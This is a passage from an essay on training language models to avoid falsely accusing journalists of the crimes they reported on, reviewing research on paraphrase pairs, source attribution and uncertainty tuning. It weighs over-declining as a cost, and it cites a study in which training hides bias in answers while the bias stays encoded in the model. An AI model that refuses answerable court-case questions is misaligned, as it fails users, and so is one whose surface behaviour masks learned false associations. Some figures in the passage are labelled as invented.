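Studies of smaller models suggest that training on sentences with similar words but different meanings can improve reading. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) collected pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models scored below 40 percent when judging whether the two sentences in a pair meant the same thing. After training on such pairs, they reached 85 percent.

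Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added training examples with the subject and object swapped to teach BERT that "the lawyer saw the actor" doesn't imply "the actor saw the lawyer" (*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*). BERT's accuracy on sentences that test sensitivity to word order rose from 28 to 73 percent, and it also improved on kinds of sentence that weren't in the added examples.

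Both experiments tested whether models could compare sentences, not whether they accused reporters of the crimes they covered. The models were text classifiers, much smaller than current chatbots. The improvement might not extend to long articles with bylines and unnamed defendants, or to facts recalled from memory.

The training pairs should use invented people, because swapping the names in a real article would give the model a false accusation to learn. Developers could also train the model to predict the answers but not the articles, which would encourage it to read the roles from the prompt instead of memorising them. A fair evaluation would use names, crimes and sentence forms that were not in the training data. Otherwise, a high score might mean only that the model had learned the format of the test.

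### Teaching a model where a fact came from

Ordinary training doesn't require a model to remember which document a fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) added an identifier to each training document and then taught a small model to cite the right identifier with its answer. The model learned to do this for invented biographies while losing little of its ability to predict text. The citations worked well only when the training data included varied versions of the documents.

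This tested whether the model cited the right document, which is a different problem from role confusion. A model could falsely accuse Quill and still correctly cite her article as the document it learned from. The citation would help a careful reader find the mistake, but it might also make the accusation more convincing, as Judge Durkin observed about Google's links.

Labels might help more if they identified who wrote the text. A developer could put "Author: Mara Quill" in a separate field before each article, use the same format for millions of other documents, and train the model to answer questions about who wrote what. The model might then learn that names in this field usually belong to people outside the story. To test this, researchers could train one copy on articles with these fields and another on the same articles with ordinary bylines, then ask both about the reporters without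 supplying the articles. The labels would have failed if both copies were equally likely to accuse reporters of the acts they had reported on.

### Teaching a model to decline

A model that has stored nothing about Quill except her byline should reply that it has no record of a conviction. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained models to express uncertainty about questions they had answered wrongly. The models became better at declining questions they couldn't answer, including questions from tasks not used in training.

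The method tested for missing knowledge in general. Role confusion may be harder to catch, because a model that is uncertain about facts it hasn't learned can still be confident in a false association it has learned. Developers would need to include training questions about reporters, witnesses and whistleblowers, and check the model's answers against reliable sources. Simply adding new facts about these people may be risky. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that as models learned unfamiliar facts during fine-tuning, they made more errors about facts they already knew.

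Training a model to decline can also make it decline too often. In the invented results above, the fine-tuned model accused 22 percent of reporters when it had no article to read. Suppose further training lowered this to 4 percent but also lowered the share of real offenders it identified from 90 to 50 percent. The model would then be much less useful for questions about court cases. An instruction in the prompt, like the one that helped GPT-4 recognise quoted hate speech, would be easier to try first and should be tested on both measures.

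Training can improve a model's answers without removing the association. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues report in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* that training made models' answers less biased while the bias remained in their activations. If the same happened with Quill, a model might decline the direct question about her conviction but still describe her as a fraudster in a biography or a story. After training, researchers should therefore ask for a biography and a story, and use a probe or an intervention to check whether her name still activates the association with fraud.
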